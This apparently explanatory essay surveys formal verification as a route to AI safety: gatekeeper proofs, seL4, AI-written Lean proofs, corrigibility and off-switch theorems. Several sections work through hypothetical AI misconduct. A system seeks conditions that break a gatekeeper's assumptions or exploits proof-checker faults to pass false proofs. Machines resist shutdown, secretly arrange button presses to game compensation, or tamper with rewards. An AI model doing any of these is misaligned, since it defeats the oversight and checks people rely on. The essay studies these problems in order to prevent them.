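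When the gatekeeper refuses full acceleration, it can still let the AI system hold 10 m/s for one more interval instead of braking, because that needs only 1 + 12.5 = 13.5 metres. André Platzer and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon have built KeYmaera X, a prover for systems like this one, in which software makes decisions at intervals and the vehicle moves continuously in between.

Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 10.2² ÷ 6 = 17.34 metres to stop, or about 18.4 including the 1.01 metres it travels before braking. A gatekeeper that still uses the dry-road figure allows full acceleration at 14.015 metres from the obstacle, then brakes as hard as it can, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 5.1 m/s, or about 18 km/h. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its premise about braking is false. Any proof about a physical machine depends in this way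 on its model of the world.

The designers could assume 3 m/s² in all weather. The vehicle would then also be safe on this wet road, but on dry roads it would have to stop using full acceleration more than 4 metres earlier than necessary. Ice would require an even lower figure.

### Why such proofs look feasible

The dose limit and the braking rule concern signals that cross an interface the engineers designed. Doses and accelerations are numbers, and everybody agrees on what it means for one number to exceed another. This advantage shrinks when the output is language. A gatekeeper can easily enforce a limit of 500 characters on a message, but we can infer almost nothing from the limit about what a reader will do after reading the message.

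Engineers also don't need to understand what the AI system is trying to do, because the braking theorem holds "for every acceleration that the AI system might request", whether careless or hostile. But the system's aims can still affect how likely the theorem's assumptions are to fail. A careless system might only occasionally end up 14 metres from an obstacle on a wet road, whereas one that wanted to crash could look for wet roads. An estimate of the world model's failure rate based on ordinary use may therefore be much too low for a system that benefits from the failures.

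Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted system can do the finding. If it fails, people lose some performance but no safety, provided the fallback is available. This approach saves the most work when engineers can do the difficult proof in advance. A person or a proof assistant proves the braking theorem once, and after that the gatekeeper evaluates one short formula ten times a second.

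Finally, engineers can choose a design because it is easy to verify. The developers of the seL4 microkernel, for instance, ran most of its code with interrupts switched off, so that they rarely had to reason about one task interrupting another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) found that AI agents asked to write programs and prove them correct sometimes made a similar choice, replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. Engineers can't choose the design of a neural network that already exists, which is one reason to prove properties of the gatekeeper instead.

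### What engineers have verified

The seL4 microkernel is a very small operating-system kernel that gives each program its own memory and controls how programs communicate. Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof about it in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took just over two person-years. The proof took around 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

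The theorem is that the kernel's C code never does anything its abstract specification rules out. It follows that the kernel never crashes, overruns a buffer or loops forever. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors. It also showed that the kernel stops one program from changing or reading another's data, unless whoever configured the system gave it permission. These results don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. While proving the C code correct, the team found 160 faults. Testing and other methods had caught only 16 of them.

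A kernel like this could contain an untrusted AI agent. The agent could not escape by exploiting a mistake in the verified code, but it could still do anything its permissions allow.

The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a team of professional hackers easily took control of its computers. The researchers then moved its critical functions onto seL4 and rewrote important parts of the software in languages that exclude common memory faults. In 2015 they gave the hackers access to the part of the system that ran the camera. After six weeks, the hackers still couldn't break out of that part or disturb the flight controls.

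The HACMS proofs showed that programs were kept separate and that particular kinds of fault were absent. They did not show that the helicopter would fly well or that its operators would give it sensible orders. The hackers' failure is empirical evidence rather than proof, and suggests that the assumptions behind the proofs held up against one skilled team for six weeks.

The guarantee that Andrew Dickson mentions for the Perseverance lander covered only bugs in its software. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, a radio signal from Mars took about 11 minutes to reach Earth and the descent lasted about seven, so the software had to manage the whole landing without human help. But the landing also needed a heat shield that survived, a parachute that opened at supersonic speed, and an atmosphere close to the one the engineers had modelled. The engineers had to rely on tests, simulations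 and experience from earlier missions for those.

### How far AI now writes the proofs

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and only a few projects could commit that much labor. Whether proofs of control can become routine therefore depends partly on how much of this work AI can do.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task and could read the verifier's error messages between attempts. In Dafny, a language in which an automated solver fills in much of the proof, 82 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one model. The figure was 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model solved 68 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 31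 per cent in Verus and 18 per cent in Lean. Most of these tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

The same researchers also measured progress on an older test in which the program already exists and the model only has to help Dafny verify it. The best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

Larger projects are harder because a proof about one file may depend on facts about many others. The 500 proof tasks in *VeriSoftBench* (2026) come from existing Lean projects, and success fell as the chains of dependencies grew longer. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 whole software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. An agent passed a project only if it wrote every missing function and proved every specification. The best agent passed 27 of the 43, and ten were not passed by any agent. On those harder projects, agents tended to work on each specification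 separately instead of first building the library of shared lemmas they needed.

Agents do best when an earlier version of the work already settles what counts as correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97 per cent of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof assistant to another, and proved that the translations matched the originals. People solved six very hard cases in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people more than two and a half years. The company is describing its own system, but its account fits with Google DeepMind's largely AI-written proof about Signal.

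### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at other points whose real part is ½. The positions of those other points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

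Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof on the basis of four checks.

The people checking the proof began with its statement. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months before anyone had a proof. Next, dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Then somebody wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's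 theorem matched it exactly. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The final check took 27 minutes and 42 seconds with one checker and 3 minutes and 15 seconds with another, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem for about six weeks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said publicly that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

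This is the gatekeeper pattern applied to mathematics. Claude, an untrusted system, produced an argument that nobody could follow, small programs checked it, and people accepted the result without having to ask what Claude was trying to do. This is strong evidence that the pattern can work for very large proofs. But a rejected proof would have harmed nobody, so the checkers needed no fallback. They also had minutes, whereas the gatekeeper in the vehicle has less than a tenth of a second.

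### Attacks on the checker

If a powerful AI system needs a proof to get an action approved and can't find a valid one, it may look for a fault in the proof checker. The proof checker Lean had such a fault until its developers fixed it in July 2026. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could make Lean's kernel, the small part that everything else relies on, accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

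Using several independent checkers protects less well against an attacker than against accidental errors. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the fault in Lean's kernel but had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel fault, showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

The Lean developer Joachim Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). That formal proof assumes only that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran their checks on an exported file containing only data, so any malicious code in the original 17 million lines could not run during the checks.

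Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about the agents mathematicians use today. But a gatekeeper has to withstand systems that may have much more to gain from a false proof, so its designers have good reason to adopt both precautions.

### What better provers leave to the specification

The Riemann proof was fairly easy to trust because experts had agreed on a precise statement in advance. Even in mathematics, such agreement does not always exist. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

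The post also discusses the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, let alone prove it. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved these results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with verified Lean code could easily have thought it did.

The clearest measurements for software come from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which provides formal specifications for 500 real problems in open-source programs. When Claude Opus 4.8 attempted these problems, about a quarter of its repairs that passed every test still gave a wrong result on some input. Given a correct formal specification, the model solved 95 per cent of the problems, up from 85 per cent without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none, and only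 56 per cent of its specifications passed an audit.

Most of the bad specifications covered only part of what the program should do. One of the 500 problems concerns the rectangle that a plotting program draws around a set of points. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the rectangle and each of the four sides to touch at least one point. Without the requirement about the sides, any rectangle containing the points would pass, however large, and the proof would still be valid. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak in the same way. Another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals.

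If a specification demands too much, as in the false version of Fermat's theorem, nobody can prove it, and people look for the mistake. Ye and colleagues used this deliberately by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and found several errors that human reviewers had missed. Attempting a proof doesn't expose a specification that demands too little, because weakening a specification makes it easier to prove. This is the more dangerous mistake in safety work, because users complain when a gatekeeper wrongly forbids an action, but may not notice that it wrongly permits one until there is an accident.

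In the Riemann case, auditors could at least ignore 17 million lines and examine one short statement and the definitions behind it. A braking rule is also short, and an engineer can compare its figure of 4 m/s² with measurements from real roads. The audit grows quickly as the property becomes more ambitious. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, even though mathematicians agree on what the conjecture means.

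## Proving alignment: what the theorem would have to say

Mathematicians had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before they had a proof. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a machine to be aligned. The closest attempt is Stuart Russell's sketch in *Human Compatible*.

### The terms of Russell's sketch

Russell's theorem would begin by describing the machine: its components, how they connect to each other and to the world, and what feedback each one learns from. It would conclude that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is almost as good for humans as the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. Russell leaves the details of the machine blank, so the conclusion is more worth examining.

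Theorists can define "the best achievable" once somebody has said what counts as valuable. They compare a learning machine with an ideal rival that already knows how its surroundings work, and call the difference in their scores the learner's regret. But they can guarantee low regret only if the machine can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it must pull one of two levers, and it has no way to tell which one destroys the building. The ideal rival always pulls the harmless lever, while a learner destroys the building half the time, however good its design. Russell's theorem would need a premise that excludes such traps or gives the machine some warning of them.

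Probability has had standard axioms since the 1930s, but the theorem must specify what is random. If only the training process is random, a probability of 0.999 means that 999 training runs in 1,000 produce a good machine, provided the world is as the designers assumed. If the theorem also covers uncertainty about the world, someone has to assign a probability to each possibility.

"Close" needs a unit and a threshold. Suppose the best behaviour always produces a value of 100. A machine that produces 100 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −900 in the remaining case averages 99, which is within 1 per cent of the best, and it matches the best exactly with probability 0.999. Both figures are the same whether −900 represents a minor loss or the end of civilisation.

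"Value" has a precise definition for one perfectly consistent person. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices between gambles obey four axioms, a utility function describes those choices. The function gives every outcome a number, and the person always picks the gamble with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Real people often break the axioms, so an alignment theorem would have to specify which of their conflicting choices express what they value.

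"For humans" is harder still, because a utility function has no natural scale. Say Ann gives plan A a score of 10 and plan B a score of 4, while Ben gives A 0 and B 5. Plan A has the higher total, 10 to 9. Doubling all of Ben's scores describes exactly the same preferences, but now plan B has the higher total, 14 to 10. Economists and philosophers have proposed ways to put different people's scores on a common scale, but they disagree about which to use. They also disagree about how to count people who may never be born, or wishes that a person would drop after thinking them over.

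A mathematician could answer each of these questions with a definition in the theorem. The proof might then succeed, but it would show only that the machine is beneficial according to those definitions. A specialist could defend a choice of definition for "probability", "close" and "the best achievable", but people have disagreed for centuries about the choices needed to define "value" and "humans".

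### Whether anyone will write the specification

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, who works on AI safety and writes proofs in Coq, sorted opinions about safe AI by whether anyone will ever write down a specification of safety. If safety is formally specifiable, somebody will eventually express it in mathematics and turn that into something a computer can use. If it is only informally specifiable, somebody will write an account of it, but nobody will turn that account into something a computer can use. If it is nonspecifiable, nobody will ever write an adequate account. Dougherty concedes that the line between formal and informal may be a matter of effort, since a specification that takes ten times as much engineering is infeasible in practice.

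Russell describes a machine that learns human preferences from behaviour. Dougherty reads this description as a proposed specification, which suggests that Russell is betting on formal specification. But the description is far from mathematically precise. Russell also worries that people will become feeble by relying on machines, a danger that is hard to express as a fault in a program.

Dougherty mainly objects to the word "provable". He thinks Russell explains well how a proof depends on its premises, but not how anyone would get from that description to verified software. He also dislikes the phrase "very high probability", because it allows a different theorem for each level of acceptable risk. Where one mistake could kill everyone, he would prefer a design that needs no risk threshold. No proof about a physical machine can completely remove the need for one, since its assumptions always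 have some chance of being false.

The complaint about "provable" is fair if the word means a machine-checked proof about a running program. Russell and his colleagues have instead proved theorems about idealised agents with stipulated aims and beliefs. The best known is about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a human and a machine both try to maximise the human's utility, but the machine is unsure what that utility is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied a very small game of this type in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The machine is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

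Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for a human who never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine waits because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

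Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. When *e* exceeds 0.4, this falls below 2 and the machine prefers to bypass the human. If the human decides by tossing a coin, for example, waiting is worth only 6 − 10 × 0.5 = 1.

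The machine's confidence matters just as much. If it assigns probability *p* to the action being good, where *p* is at least ½, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the machine would be wrong if it acted. So in this example the machine defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make. Once it has learned enough to be 99 per cent sure, it will no longer wait for a human who errs 2 per cent of the time, since acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7.

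A machine can reasonably withhold its off switch if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But if the machine is confident and wrong, people can't switch it off when they need to.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that the human lets an action worth *U* go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* = 10, the human allows an action worth −10 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −50 less than 1 per cent of the time. In the running example, *e* is then 0.27 and the machine still waits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this formula typically unrealistic. It works out the machine's best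 choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics.

All these results assume that the machine is already trying to maximise the human's utility. They show that an aligned machine with suitable doubts will accept an off switch, but not that any particular machine is aligned, which Russell's theorem would have to establish.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

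The machine's doubts also have to be the right ones. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of what people might value removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.)

An invented variation on the off-switch game shows how this can happen. The action is really worth +10 or −10, as before, but a programmer mistypes the bad case as +1. The machine now calculates that the action is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 on average and can't do harm. Waiting for a faultless human would also be worth 6.4, and waiting for one who ever makes mistakes would be worth less. The machine would treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

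Mistaken beliefs about people can have the same effect. Suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time, but the machine estimates 45 per cent. It calculates that waiting is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so it acts, even though waiting would have been worth 5.5.

Carey argues that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on weaker assumptions, for example that one small verified module is correct, rather than on a whole model of human values and its probabilities. This is close to a gatekeeper. Carey also describes problems with simple ways of doing this in a machine that learns values, so the proposal is still a research direction.

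A machine can also fail to learn what someone wants even if its model is correct. Suppose it thinks a person is equally likely to want only tea or to like tea and coffee equally. The person chooses tea. Someone who wants only tea would always choose it, and someone who likes both would choose it half the time, so the chance that this person wants only tea rises from ½ to ⅔. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if a choice is among the best under two different goals, observing it once cannot make the machine certain which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

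Ten choices of tea in a row would bring the probability above 99.9 per cent. But some goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the machine has seen. A manager who wants healthy patients and a manager who wants records that show healthy patients may make identical decisions for years, until one of them gets the chance to alter the records. The machine can't learn which goal it should adopt from more observation of the same kind.

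### Theorems about corrigibility

Because alignment is hard to define, some researchers have tried to prove a narrower property, corrigibility. A machine is corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it, shut it down or change its goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible machine to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired.

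The term comes from "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their criteria, a corrigible machine

- shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button,
- does not stop people from pressing it,
- does not try to press it or get it pressed,
- builds only successors and helpers that also obey shutdown commands, and
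- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues considered a machine with one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down, where a button determines which one applies. Suppose the machine expects a score of 10 from working and 5 from shutting down after the button is pressed. It will then try to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 15 instead, the machine will try to get the button pressed.

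Stuart Armstrong had proposed fixing this by adding points to make up the difference. If the designers add 5 points whenever somebody presses the button, both outcomes score 10, and the machine has no incentive to cause or prevent a press. It also has no incentive to keep the button working. If repairing a frayed wire in the button would lower the machine's score by 0.01 points, it will leave the wire alone. For the same reason, it won't make any effort to give its successors a working button.

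Compensation can also give the machine an incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose the designers raise the score after a press to the average score when nobody presses the button. The work turns out to be worth 20 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is 10. The machine could secretly arrange for somebody to press the button whenever the work will be worth 0. Every case without a press would then score 20, so the compensation would raise the other cases to 20 as well. The machine's average score would double without any improvement in its work. Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all their criteria, and they left the problem open.

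*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer for machines that maximise a utility function and proves that it keeps them corrigible in a large set of model worlds, called non-hostile. In those worlds, the machine also has an incentive to protect the important parts of the layer. A hostile world may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, so anyone who relies on the theorem has to assume that our world contains no such forces.

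Nayebi instead starts by proving that no single reward can work in certain worlds. In these worlds the machine can switch itself off and receive no reward from then on. It can also tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Some catastrophes give a small positive reward by mistake. A machine that simply adds up its rewards will prefer a catastrophe to shutdown, and tampering to either. The result depends heavily on the mistake in the reward, but designers do make mistakes like that.

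The alternative is a machine with five scores. In the one-round version, the deference score is +1 if the machine waits for the human and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The truthfulness score is +1 if everything the machine says is true and −1 otherwise. A switch score penalises changes in whether the off switch works, and a caution score penalises actions that change how well the machine could pursue various other goals. The fifth score is for the task itself. The machine maximises the sum of these scores, weighted so that safety comes first.

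Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10, and the weights are 170 for deference, 90 for truthfulness, 60 for caution and 1 for the task. Acting without permission lowers the machine's score by 2 × 170 = 340 points. It could gain at most 2 × 90 = 180 points for truthfulness, 60 for caution and 20 for the task, or 260 in total. It will therefore wait, however attractive the task looks and however unreliable the human is.

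The switch score is missing from this sum because, as Nayebi defines it for one round, it is always 0. The switch counts as working if waiting and then receiving the shutdown command leads to a "shutdown state". But any state this sequence leads to is a shutdown state by definition, so the switch counts as working even if somebody has cut its wire. Nayebi's theorem that the machine preserves access to the switch is true in the same way as the theorem about the sorting program that returns an empty list. A better definition could probably repair the theorem, but a proof checker would not have detected the problem.

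A machine that always waits can also do harm. In the off-switch example, if the human decides wrongly 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 7 = −1, which is worse than switching off. Nayebi proves more generally that a machine can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa. To show that this design does no harm on average, he adds two assumptions. The human must be vigilant, switching the machine off whenever that is the better choice given what the human knows, and shutting down must not itself be harmful on average. This proves only that the expected value is at least zero, whereas Russell wants it to be close to the best achievable.

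In practice the machine would have to learn its scores from data. Nayebi shows that in a single round the chance of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. But the learning error in this bound is the largest error over every possible history, including histories unlike anything in the training data, so tests on a sample can't establish it.

He extends the guarantee to machines that act over many steps and build helpers. He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every machine an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Auditing is feasible over a limited number of steps.

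Nayebi's design resembles a proof of control more than its subject suggests, because it limits the machine's conduct and leaves the objective to the task score. But a gatekeeper enforces its limits from outside the machine, while the limits in Nayebi's design hold only if the machine is maximising the weighted sum. It is very hard to establish what a trained neural network is maximising.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

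Yudkowsky wanted a self-modifying machine to prove, before each rewrite, that the new version would keep the same objective. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a machine and its successor reason from the same axioms, and each acts only after proving that the action is safe. The machine can't foresee every action its successor will take, so to approve the successor it needs a general rule that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe.

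Löb showed in 1955 that axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove *X*, then *X* is true" only if they also prove *X* itself. If a machine's axioms prove this rule for every statement *X*, they therefore prove "releasing the poison gas is safe", and they prove the same of every other action. Axioms that prove every action safe are useless, so a machine with useful axioms can't prove the rule for every statement.

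The machine can avoid the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms and assuming, as an extra axiom of its own, that the weaker ones are trustworthy. But each rewrite uses up one such assumption, so a machine that starts with 10,000 can approve a chain of at most 10,000 rewrites. The designers could start with a far larger number, so the limit is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Still, no version can fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. For a related reason, Joachim Breitner's proof about the checker con-leche has to assume that set theory is consistent.

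Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the obstacle matters much for safety. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, quotes him as expecting any machine that reasons as well as a person to handle the question as an ordinary decision under uncertainty about mathematics. People make such decisions all the time, since nobody has proved that their own future reasoning will be sound.

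The same participant points out that "the successor keeps the same objective" is a much narrower claim than "running this AI system will be beneficial", and much easier to formalise. He had not found a serious proposal for formalising the broader claim. Even a complete solution to Löb's obstacle would help only if the original objective was right, because a machine with a harmful objective could use the solution to pass that objective to its successor unchanged.

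### Why objectives are harder to specify than limits

A limit divides outcomes into permitted and forbidden ones, and engineers can draw the line where it is easy to state. The hospital pump's limit, for example, refers to one number. An objective has to rank every outcome the machine could bring about, including those nobody has imagined, because the machine uses the ranking to choose between them. A nurse or a second device may still deal with something the pump's limit leaves out, such as the patient's allergies, but a machine assigns no value to anything its objective leaves out and will sacrifice all of it for the slightest gain in what the objective counts.

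Objectives also depend more on disputed philosophy than prohibitions do. Doctors with very different moral views can agree that a patient should receive at most 5 milligrams of a drug an hour, but they would find it much harder to agree on how to weigh one patient's pain against another's extra year of life. MIRI adds that people are notoriously bad at philosophy, so waiting for a consensus is a poor plan. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that simple prohibitions could rule out catastrophe without that consensus.

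The argument's other premise is that a powerful optimiser finds the errors in its objective, so better search makes it more likely to go wrong as well as better at its task. Suppose a machine scores possible plans, and one plan in 100,000 receives a hugely inflated score because of a mistake in the objective. If the machine considers ten plans, the chance that any of them is faulty is only 1 in 10,000. If it considers a million, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent, and the machine will pick a faulty plan because that plan has the highest score.

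One participant in the 2019 thread imagines training a neural network to recognise smiling faces, then giving a very capable machine the goal of producing whatever the network recognises as smiling faces. In the laboratory, the machine can only make the scientists smile, so it appears to work. Once it has more power, it fills the universe with cameras pointed at pictures of smiling faces.

Limits can have gaps to exploit too. For example, a system trying to crash a vehicle can look for wet roads. But a system under limits looks for gaps only if its own aims give it a reason to, whereas a machine that maximises a flawed objective has a reason to exploit the flaw from the start.

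Russell answers that nobody should write the objective down, since the machine can stay uncertain about it and learn. In the thread, alignment researcher John Wentworth compared such a machine to a genie asked to study someone for a year, find out what would make them happiest, and then provide it. That wish may be safe if the genie already understands "happy" as people do, but a machine does not start with that understanding. Its designers have to give it something to learn from, such as smiles, purchases or stated approval, and a mistake in that choice does the same damage as an error in a written objective.

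AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports that Shah has less faith than MIRI in anyone's ability to prove AI systems safe. Shah is also most likely the person arguing with Wentworth, who doubted that advanced AI would pursue any goal so single-mindedly, because people don't. Wentworth replied that a machine with less power to optimise is safer only to the extent that it can't achieve much. That seems too strong, since a machine could be very good at carrying out specific instructions without pursuing an open-ended goal. But Wentworth's point does apply to Russell's theorem, which requires behaviour close to the best achievable and therefore a powerful optimiser.

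### Whether the proof would be easy once alignment is understood

Wentworth agreed that nobody could yet state the theorem. He thought stating it was nearly the whole problem. Once it was stated, he expected a proof to be little harder than designing the machine, and easy enough that a team of experts could reliably finish it in a year or two.

Wentworth used sorting as his example. A programmer can prove that a sorting program works without examining every possible list, by using an insight into what "sorted" means, such as the fact that checking neighbouring pairs is enough. The program relies on the same insight, so once the programmer has both, the proof takes little extra work. Wentworth expected the same of alignment. If researchers understood what it means for a machine to deceive people, they would use that understanding to build a machine that could not do so, rather than build one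 first and then search for deception in every situation.

His opponent thought this might never be possible, because key concepts such as "deception", "want" and "aligned" may have no exact definition, even though people can recognise clear cases. If so, testing can work even though proof is not possible. Someone watching Alice and Bob talk may be able to tell that Bob is manipulating her, but a proof that Bob will never manipulate anyone has to cover every conversation he could ever have.

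The two of them traced their disagreement to an older question about whether there is an exact theory of rational agents to be found, as there was for planets, or only a collection of useful rough concepts. Wentworth leaned towards an exact theory, though with reservations. He also said the proof would matter less than what it revealed about the researchers. If they couldn't produce one, they probably didn't understand the machine well enough to predict whether it was safe.

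Experience with software supports only part of Wentworth's view. The seL4 microkernel had a clear specification, yet its proof took about ten times as much work as its code. Since then, AI has greatly reduced the human labor in large proofs, as the work on Signal and the Riemann hypothesis shows. That makes his forecast about the proof more plausible than it was in 2019. But those two cases provide little evidence about the definition, because people already knew what they wanted to prove.

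There would also be no guarantee that a definition of alignment was the right one. The participant who quoted Christiano thought the only way to gain confidence in such a definition was for many competent researchers to look for flaws and fail to find any. They would at least have less to examine, since a definition is much smaller than a whole AI system. But the proof might take a lot of resources to find, and a machine built to suit the proof might be unable to compete with others.

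Another participant proposed the more modest goal of proving that an AI system is safe in a mathematical model and testing the model's assumptions separately. Evidence about the assumptions could come from experiments with learning algorithms and from neuroscience, evolutionary biology and physics. This would give alignment the same kind of conditional guarantee that engineers have for the braking rule. This approach would also need a formal definition of safety, but researchers could start with partial definitions and improve them.

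Wentworth's comparison with sorting also assumes that people write the machine themselves and can build the insight into it. Today's developers instead train a neural network on examples and have no list of the insights it uses.

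## Proving anything about a trained neural network

Suppose people did settle what alignment means, and wrote it down as a computer program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call such a program a judge. It receives an input *i* and the AI system's output *o*, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 if it isn't. The theorem to prove about a network *M* would then be short:

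for every input *i*, *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) = 1.

The judge looks only at outputs, so this theorem is easier to prove than full alignment, which would require showing what the network is trying to do. But nobody can prove even this theorem for a large network.

A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input by multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations. Developers choose the procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Logic does not forbid a proof about such a system, though some researchers argue that it does. The amount of computing required may still make one infeasible.

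### Rice's theorem

The argument from logic goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs forever". Whichever result the procedure gives for this program is wrong.

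Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. His theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Take the property "never opens the valve". A program that runs forever without doing anything has this property, and a program that opens the valve at once lacks it. Suppose somebody has a checker that decides the question for every program, and we want to know whether some program *T* stops on input *I*. We write a new program with two steps:

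1. Run *T* on *I*, without access to the valve.
2. Open the valve.

The new program opens the valve if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise never reaches the second step. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether *T* stops on *I*. Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist. The proof for other properties differs only in the second step. If a program that runs forever has the property, the second step behaves like a program that lacks it, and otherwise it behaves like a program that has it.

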